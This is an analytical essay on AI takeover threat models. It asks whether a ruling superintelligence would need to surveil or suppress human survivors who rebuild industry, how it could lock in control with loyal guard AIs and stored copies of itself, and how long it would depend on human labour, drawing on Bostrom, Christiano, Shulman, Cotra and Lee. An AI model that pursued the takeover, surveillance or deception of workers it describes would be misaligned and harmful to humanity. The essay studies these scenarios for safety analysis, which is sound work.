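Bostrom's alternative shows how an AI could be safe from humans as they are when it acts. It is much less informative about rebuilding, because the people in his scenario lose their habitat before they can rebuild anything. A ruling AI that left the mountain community alone would have to be safe from whatever the community's descendants could make over several centuries.

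A decisive strategic advantage doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence has nothing to fear from human industry. Bostrom writes that if an AI has such an advantage, "any attempt to stop it will fail", which is close to true by definition for as long as the advantage lasts. But he measures an AI's strategic abilities against those of its competitors. It has a "superpower" in technology research, for example, only if its abilities there substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A new competitor could end that superiority without the AI getting any worse.

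Bostrom gives reasons why a follower might never close the gap, comparing it to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to ride in the leader's slipstream. A follower can copy the leader's inventions only while it can still understand and build them, and a leader far enough ahead may be able to sabotage the follower's research. In six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, the second superpower trailed the first by one month to five years, often with help from spies and published research. The survivors would be generations behind and could probably learn very little from a captured machine, so they are unlikely to catch up by copying the ruling AI. They might still build an AI the way people built the first one.

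### Christiano's trillionth

In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on protecting itself from humans and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience. He put a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year.

Nobody could police a hundred thousand people on $100 a year, so the estimate assumes an incumbent vastly richer than humanity is now. *How to make the future better*, an essay on improving the long-run future, puts the energy the solar system could supply at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which gives an idea of how much richer the incumbent could be. A trillionth of that energy is a thousandth of the Earth's sunlight, which is still several times the power humanity uses today. Divided among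 a hundred thousand survivors, it comes to around a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the incumbent ran on today's world energy supply, a trillionth would be about 20 watts for all of them together.

Christiano may have been thinking of everything an AI could eventually reach, which is larger still. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach some 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars, and a trillionth of those is six million stars. But the incumbent can't use stars it hasn't reached, and in any given century it can guard the mountains only with the machines it has near the Earth. "A trillionth of its resources" could therefore be a huge amount to devote to security in the long run but a useless amount in the first year. Christiano made his estimate for a civilisation past the early window, so it would be a mistake to apply it before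 then.

Christiano doesn't say what period his other number, one in a billion, covers. If humans have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious trouble each year, the chance that they do so at least once is about 0.1% over a million years and about 63% over a billion. An incumbent planning for the very long run would need the yearly risk to be much smaller than one in a billion, or to keep falling.

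The estimate also assumes that devoting more resources to security can keep lowering the risk. If three safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a billion. But if all three are copies of the same AI, a trick that fools one may fool the others, and a fourth copy would hardly help. Christiano offers no calculation for either figure. Both are informed guesses, and the one about resources seems much safer than the one about risk, because we can estimate how much energy an incumbent might have but not how many ways there are to outwit it.

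### Guards for every human

The incumbent might spend those resources on the superintelligent police that Carl Shulman describes, several for each human. Shulman thinks running them would take little compared with the human's metabolism, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The incumbent wouldn't have to invent anything, because the police would be more copies of the "impregnable" AI and robots that the AI society already used everywhere else.

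The comparison with metabolism is plausible if AI hardware eventually becomes about as efficient as a brain. A person at rest uses about 100 watts, of which the brain takes 20. Three guards at 20 watts each would need 60 watts. A superintelligent guard might need much more, but the total could still be far less than the sunlight needed to feed one person. Crops store only about 1% of the sunlight they receive, so growing 100 watts' worth of food takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. With present-day computers, the guards would seem to need much more power, since a single server for large AI models can draw around 10,000 watts, although it can serve many users at once.

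Shulman proposes giving the guards other work, so that guarding takes fewer extra resources. They would help to run what he calls a "human habitat/retirement home" and would control the local technical infrastructure. In the mountains, a guard might operate the turbines. The villagers would have electricity, hospitals and perhaps a steelworks, but their industry would be less of a danger because the incumbent would control it and could switch off any part of it.

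This is a good answer to Soares's footnote on monitoring. The footnote makes most sense if a few watchers have to track a large population from outside. With three guards to each villager, anyone planning a secret computer hall would have guards nearby, all cleverer than the plotters. The guard at the dam would also notice if a grain store began to use as much power as a small town.

Guards are less useful against engineers the incumbent hasn't found. To find them, it has to search all the land, inhabited or not. Bostrom's scenario suggests that it could, since he imagines an AI whose strike releases tiny robots or nerve gas "from every square meter of the globe". An AI that could spread weapons so densely could presumably spread sensors instead. Powering them at half a watt per square metre of land would take about 75 terawatts, which is less than the trillionth of the solar system's energy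 worked out above. Some people might still hide deep underground, though a computing project there would need a power supply and a way to get rid of its heat.

Surveillance could also fail through neglect. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt points out that people and their organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and differ from the rest of their work. He is asking whether an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive would ever act on it, but an AI could neglect a very slight threat in the same way. An incumbent that treated humans as its lowest priority might let the guards' equipment go out of date, or forget to replace the guards. Shulman's arrangement is less prone to this problem than a purpose-built system would be, because guarding humans would closely resemble what the incumbent's machines were already doing elsewhere.

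The guards could themselves become a problem. A hundred thousand people with three guards each would live among 300,000 superintelligences, and any guard whose goals came to differ from the ruling AI's might side with the villagers. The ruling AI would therefore need a way to keep its guards loyal for as long as it kept humans under guard.

### Keeping control for very long periods

Shulman also worked on that problem in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), written with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. The paper considers how advanced AI could permanently settle features of the world. It defines lock-in as an event that greatly narrows the long-run possibilities for some feature, when people had been notably uncertain how that feature would turn out. The feature can still vary afterward, as when a regime changes a great deal but always remains the kind of regime its founders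 wanted.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long-run future, summarises a proposed method by which a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely. The dominant power aligns an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AI enough power to do so. The AI's duties include watching for anyone who tries to build military or police AIs that aren't loyal to the constitution. The dominant power stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the working AIs learn and change, the dominant power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

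A ruling AI could use the same method to preserve its own goals. Human rulers would first have to learn how to align an AI with their constitution, whereas the ruling AI could store an exact copy of itself. Bostrom describes similar precautions for self-replicating space probes, which could proofread their control software several times and use error-correcting codes to make random changes extremely unlikely.

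Copying does not fully solve the problem, though. An exact copy would have the same blind spots as the original. After a thousand years, a copy from the year of the takeover might be so far behind its successors that they could fool it. The incumbent could use a series of more recent copies, each checked by the one before, but then a mistake at any stage might pass to all the later ones. This seems a more serious danger to a mature superintelligence than anything the mountain people might do.

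Forethought argues that most of the things that have upset powerful regimes in the past would become less common. Human rulers die, but an AI can persist indefinitely with proper maintenance. Better forecasting would reduce avoidable mistakes and help with droughts, floods and disease. Advanced technology could also let rulers prevent rebellions. New inventions would stop causing upheavals once society had discovered essentially everything, which Forethought calls technological maturity. Outsiders could still interfere, unless one power controlled everything or defence was much easier than attack.

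Human survivors could fall into several of these categories. They could rebel, take advantage of a mistake, or build a rival AI that became a new outside power. The method relies on the enforcing AI to find and stop such projects, not on the survivors being too weak to matter.

An incumbent wouldn't need all of this in place on the day it took over. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers who can probably hold power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. Suppose the incumbent has a 5% chance of losing control in the first ten years, and that this chance halves in each later period even though the periods get longer. Its chance of ever losing control is then a little under 10%, with more than half of that risk in the first ten years. If the chance stayed at 5% in every period, it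 would eventually lose control. Lasting control therefore depends on the risk falling fast enough, and a human population that slowly gained the means to build a rival AI would raise that risk.

### Ignored humans and watched humans

People who say that rebuilding would be irrelevant to a secure superintelligence may mean that humans would pose no threat even if it ignored them, or that they would pose no threat because it was watching them and would step in. The difference would matter if the superintelligence removed every guard and sensor near the Earth for a thousand years, with no plan to check what happened. It would be just as safe under the first claim, but under the second, humans might have a rival AI by the time it looked again.

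Christiano, Shulman and the lock-in paper all support the claim that humans are harmless to a secure superintelligence that watches them, but none of them shows that humans would be harmless without that monitoring. Christiano's incumbent spends at least a little on its safety, Shulman's spends on police, and the enforcing AI in the lock-in paper watches for disloyal AI projects.

Watching people is a mild form of suppression, at least if the watcher is prepared to intervene. Surveillance would not make the incumbent any safer if nothing stopped the villagers from training a dangerous AI. How much the villagers lost would depend on what the guards allowed. Shulman thought that the incumbent would need few resources to avoid confining humans to the solar system or to low technology. His guards might let the community build chemical plants and spacecraft and stop only the few projects that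 could lead to a rival. The villagers might go for centuries without seeing a guard interfere, and their children would be far better off than under a ban on electricity, but the community still couldn't take back control.

Soares and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. In their replies to him, neither Christiano nor Shulman denies that humans might build another superintelligence if nothing stopped them. They think the incumbent could easily stop them without killing anyone. This disagreement matters to the people in the valley, but step 3 of the original argument mostly holds, since rebuilt industry could still threaten an incumbent that ignored it.

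The best argument that an incumbent could safely ignore human industry comes from space settlement. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies still within reach. An incumbent could do this long before the survivors made their first chip. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owner could keep them indefinitely. A human-built rival might become just as intelligent as the incumbent but find nearly everything already taken. The incumbent could lose the Earth, and perhaps the whole solar system, without losing a noticeable share of what it owned.

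In that case, a superintelligence really would be indifferent to humans rebuilding, but this depends on how war between star systems would work, which nobody knows. Forethought notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way past them. Watching the Earth would also take so little energy that it would be odd for a superintelligence with that much to protect not to do it.

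Bostrom also gives a reason not to rely on humans staying weak. He argues that a civilisation with no more technology than humanity has today could go on to colonise a large part of the reachable universe if it acted as a unit, was patient and careful about existential risks, and faced no intelligent opposition. He suggests that humans may have passed this threshold in the Stone Age, at least in principle. Survivors whom the incumbent ignored would face no opposition until they reached something it wanted to keep. They might well fail to be united or careful, as people have so far. But an incumbent that ignored them would be relying on their continued bad judgement, even though they would have time to try many times.

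Killing all humans might not end the need for surveillance either. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would eventually become intelligent enough to rebuild civilisation. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time for this. An incumbent that cared about rivals over such periods would have to destroy the biosphere or monitor it. Humans would need much closer monitoring than other mammals, because they could build an AI within generations. But an incumbent that left anything alive on Earth would probably want some sensors there anyway.

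An incumbent could also try to change the survivors so that it no longer needed to watch them. Forethought argues that a future dictator would not need surveillance if he could be certain that his subjects would never rebel, and that rulers may gain this certainty by designing the people they rule. It expects sufficiently advanced technology to let people choose the preferences of their biological children as well as those of AIs. The incumbent might use this technology on the mountain community, so that later generations farmed, repaired the dam and never wanted to build a thinking machine. It could then safely ignore them, but it would have interfered with them far more deeply than Shulman's guards would.

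## How long an AI would depend on human labour

An AI that can put guards in every village must already have its own robots and factories, but one that had only just taken over might have very few. If people still ran its power stations and chip plants, it could not destroy human industry without cutting off its own electricity and spare parts. Those people would also have leverage over it, because they could seriously harm it just by refusing to work. Forecasts of when AI will stop needing human labour range from a few years to never.

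### What the machines would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. The population consists of AI systems and the chips, robots, power stations and factories they rely on. It would be self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

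If everyone died tonight, today's AIs would fail at the first task, maintenance. Cooling pumps wear out, power lines come down and power stations run short of fuel. Just to keep the existing chips running, robots would have to refuel the power stations and repair, then eventually replace, the equipment. The AIs could at first multiply through software, for example by training smaller models to do the same work so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. Other robots would have to build housing for the chips and new power stations to supply them. The robots would wear out too, so the AIs would also need factories for robots and their motors and gears.

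To keep growing for centuries, the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what humans know.

An AI clever enough to do these jobs could still depend on people. It might know how to run a power station with robots while people still did the work by hand. If those people died, it might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that this dependence would last, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their work. She would be surprised if the AI industry took more than a couple of years to adopt the necessary abilities once they existed.

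She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing without us for centuries.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But she thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while they still needed people for important physical tasks. Human workers would have the most leverage between such a takeover and the point when the AIs no longer needed them.

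### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades about when AI would become self-sufficient. Lee, who writes for *Understanding AI*, put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

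After years of reporting on robots, Lee has learned to expect delays. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

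Lee expects humanoid robots to be much harder to build. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once a prototype has all the abilities of a human worker, Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

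He also thinks most factories will have little reason to buy them. A simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply if a person brings it the box of parts. Industry could therefore automate 95 or 99% of its work and still employ people for the rest.

Cotra mainly replied that robots probably lack good brains more than good bodies. If AI became clever enough to operate the robots that already exist, it would have thousands of them to start with, and production is growing. Lee worried that much of what factory workers know has never been written down. Cotra answered that companies would make money by training AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out an unfamiliar task from textbooks and by trial and error. She also thought AIs might not need humanoid robots, because they could direct people in laboratories to develop small, self-replicating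 machines partly based on biology. Lee accepted that clever enough AIs would probably find a way to manage without human labour, but he thought it could take them decades.

Some of Lee's reasons apply less well after a takeover. An incumbent has no shareholders and can use robots that no business would buy. Suppose a robot works for *T* hours before it breaks, and other robots need *R* hours to repair it, including making the parts. Repairs then take up *R*/*T* of the robots' labour. A factory owner might send back a robot that lasts 100 hours and takes 20 to repair, but a fleet of them would still have four-fifths of its time for other work. If *R* is larger than *T*, the fleet will shrink, however clever the AI controlling it is. Lee himself said that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week.

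A takeover could also make the AI's self-sufficiency harder to achieve. Robot makers buy parts from many countries, and an AI that won control by fighting might have wrecked some of their suppliers.

### Robots in late 2026

Recent evidence supports Lee on hands and repairs. 古月 (2026), in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, an article for the Chinese news site Caijing, reported that the more capable robot hands cost from over 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan and last between a few weeks and two or three months in continuous factory work. One company found that a much cheaper hand broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The article also cites a brand of robot that produces only 50 to 70% as much per hour as a human worker. Reliability is also a problem, because a robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 90% of the time, and a hundred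 in a row about 37%. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, found that prices were falling but nobody had shown the hands to be reliable at a competitive cost.

Cotra's view that brains are the bigger problem has some support too. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56% of tasks such as folding towels and making beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). With a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, they completed 9%. Better training data made the difference, with no improvement in the hands. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects AI to overcome its trouble with touch and contact in one to three years.

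Both Cotra and Lee said they would watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee would take a rapid rise as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The number has risen fast. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted about 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reported that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. But only 18% of the robots Counterpoint counted, about 4,000, went to factories and warehouses. More than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and collecting training data. In the third quarter, theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub.

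Some companies that make robots for work have barely begun selling them. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. So the rise that Lee was looking for has started, but robots have not yet replaced many workers.

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast as they would without AI, and that simply extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year. A superintelligence would presumably be good at designing robot hands, but it would still have to wait for factories to be built. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot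 production scale up*, that usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

Lee's median of 50 years seems too long if superintelligence comes soon, because it depends on robot engineering continuing at roughly the pace he is used to. Cotra's five years would require robots to go from handing out photographs at trade fairs to running mines, and her ten seems more believable. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who is more cautious than many about sudden progress, has a median of 2040 for full automation, which is much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's.

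### A thousand workers or tens of millions

A ruling AI could get most of the benefit of self-sufficiency before it replaced every worker. Cotra and Lee discussed an AI population that needed only about a thousand people, who would do unskilled jobs wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Cotra thought this plausible if millions of robots did everything else. Lee agreed that AI could run a society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thought this would require tens of millions of people.

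His reason was that the work has to be done in many different places. Someone has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the building to connect a cable, and a mine in Chile needs a person in Chile even if robots do 99% of the work there. When Cotra pressed him, he said he didn't know whether the total number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions, but he was sure it was more than thousands.

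Lee was thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products. An incumbent AI could give up most of them, including cars, clothes and telephone lines to villages, except where its workers needed them. It would still need the chip industry, which has suppliers all over the world, so Lee's point about scattered jobs partly applies. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to count them across the whole industry and track how the number changes. For now, the industry's growth is creating human jobs. Burleigh predicts that the US energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030 because of AI (*America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030*, 2026).

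The AI would also depend on human labour for longer if it needed more robots. Epoch AI found that supplies of one part, a precision gear used in robot joints, limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. At that rate, two million robots would take four years to build and 100 million would take 200 years, unless someone built more gear factories.

If the incumbent needed fifty million workers, it would also have to preserve the farms, hospitals and transport that kept them and their families alive, which would amount to much of present-day industry. If it needed only a thousand, it could house them in a few guarded compounds and let everything else collapse. Cotra points out that a small group might also consist entirely of people the incumbent had coerced or who had chosen to help it.

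However, a small workforce could have more leverage than a large one. A thousand engineers who alone knew how to fix the chip-making machines could do more harm by walking out than a million people who only carried boxes. Workers who followed instructions through an earpiece would have little to bargain with, because the AI could replace any of them within minutes. A large workforce would have to organise its strike while the AI listened, then hold out until the AI ran out of spare parts. If the strikers shut down the power stations, they would also cut off power to their own hospitals.

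### Where human leverage ends

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) measures how much a sector of the economy still needs people by how far its output would fall if every human stopped working in it. In farming, output would always have fallen by 100%, because tractors need drivers. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because computers alone win more games for a given amount of money than computers with human partners.

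Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip plants to power stations. In April, she thought that AI research was very close to adequacy, that parity might follow a couple of years later, and that supremacy might come within another year. AI production would come later, because the AI would have to install itself in many places and build many machines.

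Human leverage over an incumbent AI depends mainly on how much its production needs human labour. Suppose its industry makes 100 units of equipment a year with human help, and 8 units wear out each year. Before adequacy, the point at which machines can keep some production going alone, a general strike would stop production entirely. If the machines could make 5 units a year alone, they would have reached adequacy, but a long enough strike would still ruin the incumbent because its equipment would wear out faster than it could be replaced. If they could make 10, the incumbent would survive. Self-sufficiency therefore requires a little more than adequacy, and once the incumbent reached it, humans could no longer bring it down by refusing to work.

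Human workers would still have some leverage. If the AI killed them while it depended on them for 90% of its output, it would lose that output, so it would hesitate to do so just to remove a small danger. In Saklakov's model, removing a 1% risk that lasted ten periods is worth only about 8 periods of output. Losing 90% of output for twenty periods would be equivalent to losing about 16 periods of output. Even if AI labour had become as important as human labour, or more so, a strike might still halve production.

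Humans lose all leverage through labour once AI reaches supremacy in production, because the ruling AI would then produce more if its human workers went on strike. Cotra places this point well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient, and thinks that by then AI systems could take over the world trivially easily if they wanted to.

### Patience

Bostrom thinks humans may have passed the wise-singleton sustainability threshold in the Stone Age. The wise singleton is a patient, united and unopposed civilisation that could spread through much of the reachable universe.

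Stone Age hunters could feed themselves and have children, which gave their descendants many thousands of years to invent everything else. A superintelligence would be far cleverer than those hunters, but if it ran on ordinary computers, it wouldn't have that much time unless something kept repairing the power station. If it killed everyone too early, it could shut down within weeks, even if it was more intelligent than all of humanity had been. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

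Once an AI was barely self-sufficient, almost any rate of growth would be enough if it was willing to wait. An industry that grew by 1% a year would be about 20,000 times larger after a thousand years. A patient AI that had the Earth to itself would therefore not need supremacy before it could do without people. If there were survivors, it could not be as patient, because a mountain community whose industry doubled every 25 years would be growing nearly three times as fast.

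### Which comes first

A takeover could well come before self-sufficiency, because AI minds are improving much faster than robot bodies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November 2026, Paul Christiano predicted that AIs might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

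If an AI took over at the end of 2027 and Cotra's forecast for 2036 were about right, it would depend on human workers for about eight years. Under Lee's median forecast, it would depend on them for nearly fifty. Either period would be much longer than the year or so in which it might hope to find all the missile submarines.

The ruling AI would try to shorten this period, though, and could put many people to work on it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that AIs better than any human expert at remote work could probably use human labour to build robots for themselves. She thought they might need only a year or two to control enough machinery to make more of themselves, whether or not they had already taken over, but she was very unsure how hard this would be.

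An AI might also fail to seize power while it still needed people. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power would be much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. Cotra answers that governments and militaries may depend fully on AI systems by the time an AI tries. If Steckler is right, humans are safer now but would have less leverage after a successful takeover, because it would come later, perhaps when robots already ran the mines and power stations. In that case, humans could threaten the ruling AI only with weapons or a rival AI.

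After an early takeover, much of human industry might never collapse, so it would not need rebuilding. The ruling AI would want people to go on making steel, fertiliser and chips. It would also want to stop them from building another AI, which would be difficult because it would rely on the same engineers and chip plants needed to build a rival.

The mountain community would get little protection from any of this. Its dam supplies nothing that the incumbent needs, so the incumbent could bomb it without losing any output. But engineers who fled the chip plants might hide there, and they would bring skills that the community would otherwise take generations to recover.

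The workers who stayed would have less leverage every year, because many of them would be building the robots that would replace them. They would do best to strike early, when the incumbent needed them most, but they might not know how much time they had. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody can tell how irreplaceable they are. The incumbent would know more than its workers about how soon it could manage without them, and it would have strong reason to make that day seem further off than it was.

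## Whether the gap would keep widening while humans rebuild

Once an incumbent can manage without human workers, its lead over the survivors depends on how fast each side's industry grows. Let *a* be the number of years the incumbent's industry takes to double and *h* the number of years human industry takes. If the incumbent starts out *R*<sub>0</sub> times as large, then after *t* years the ratio between them is

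*R*(*t*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*(1/*a* − 1/*h*)</sup>.

The ratio rises if *a* is smaller than *h*, stays the same if they are equal and falls if *a* is larger.

Suppose the incumbent's industry doubles every year and the humans' grows by 10% a year. In 20 years the incumbent's industry grows about a million-fold and the humans' not quite sevenfold, so the ratio of the incumbent's industry to the humans' rises about 156,000-fold. This result depends much more on the incumbent's growth than on the humans'. If the humans managed only 5% a year, the ratio would rise about 395,000-fold. But if the humans grew at 10% and the incumbent took five years to double instead of one, the ratio would rise less than 2.5-fold.

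Neither side would grow at a constant rate for long, and output is only part of the capability gap. But the formula shows which estimates matter most.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages in which AI-run industry could speed up. At first, AIs would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Workers could become twice as productive, firms could become three times as productive, and displaced office workers could double the manual workforce. Robots would then take over all physical work, including making more robots, and output would start to compound. Eventually, very small machines would do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. A ruling AI that had killed most people would miss the tenfold gain of the first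 stage and would have to start with robots.

Forethought uses American factories to estimate how fast the robots could multiply. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made nothing but buildings and equipment, they could have duplicated their own stock in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management might make this two to four times faster, and settles on an estimate of about a year.

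As a check, Forethought considers a $100,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace. At American manual wages, the robot would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the robot population could double in five months only if new factories were built in weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about one because AIs would also do the design work cheaply. Its overall estimate for the real world is less precise, at a few years rather than months or decades.

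Growth should then accelerate, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take under five and a half years. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would produce infinitely many robots within six years, so the acceleration has to stop at some point. Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it thinks robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals do show that matter can copy itself that fast, but robots would also need chip plants to reproduce, which animals don't.

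In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar initial figure from much more detailed data. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what buildings and equipment each one held. He assumed that robots and computing replaced every worker while all other production methods stayed the same, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

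The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate *g*. If **x** lists what each industry produces in a year, then

**x** = *A***x** + *D***x** + *gB***x**,

where *A***x** is the materials and services the industries use up, *D***x** replaces worn-out equipment and *gB***x** is the new equipment they need in order to grow. Economists call the highest possible *g* the von Neumann growth rate. With a single industry it is easy to work out. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires a stock of equipment worth 50 cents. That leaves 40 cents for expansion, so the stock grows at a rate of 80% a year. If new machines start work at once, output doubles in about ten months.

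Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the doubling time of an automated US economy at 9 months if every plant runs nonstop, and about 14 months at an emergency pace. Both figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores, and results for other industrial countries are similar. Today's economy takes decades to double because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Neither limit would hold back a ruling AI with its own robots and few people to feed. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

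Reaching that speed would take longer, because existing industry makes too many consumer goods and not enough metals and machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would take four or five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. He also shows that starting small would cause surprisingly little delay. If the existing economy put just 0.1% of its output into automated industry each year, total output would still double in about twelve years. An incumbent that had wrecked many of the world's factories on its way to power might therefore lose a decade or so, provided it still had robots that could make robots.

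These estimates assume that automated factories copy factories designed for human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* examines how much faster an economy could grow without the buildings and services that exist only for those workers, and with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. None of these changes requires a new invention, so a ruling AI with no attachment to human ways of working could make them as soon as it had the robots.

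### What might slow the incumbent down

Other models give much slower growth. RAND simulated the US economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents might make it grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to ordinary growth of about 2% a year, that would double output roughly every twelve years, and a human economy growing at 10% would be catching up. Binder argues that predictions of slow growth are predictions that full automation will not happen. A self-sufficient ruling AI would already have automated everything it needed. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic theory and also concludes that growth would rise dramatically once machines could copy themselves.

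Self-sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that the AI's industry would double every year, though. If its machines made little more than replacements for worn-out equipment, its industry could spend years growing no faster than an ordinary country's economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, alignment problems and production bottlenecks. After a takeover, nobody would be left to regulate the ruling AI. Alignment problems could still slow its growth, since it might hesitate to let AIs control a billion robots if it couldn't be sure of those AIs' goals. Production bottlenecks would apply to any ruler, and chips are the most discussed example.

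One reader of Binder's calculation thought that cutting-edge chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, because the chip industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip plants. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chips, which are easier to mass-produce. Binder admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck. His argument about building more plants seems right for an economy that has already shifted toward fast growth, but less reassuring for the first few doublings, when the ruling AI would have to expand the chip industry it had inherited.

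Raw materials would limit growth less than one might expect. Copper is one of the scarcer metals, and Binder estimates that at ten times today's economy, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper and would need roughly three times as much equipment for each tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes hundreds of times as much energy to extract. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. The ruling AI could burn coal for longer if it didn't care about the climate, but the resulting climate change would harm the survivors' farms.

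Trammell and Korinek show more generally how a limited supply of natural resources slows growth. In their model, if natural resources account for 5% of the economy, output in the long run grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year and double in about four years. If technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too.

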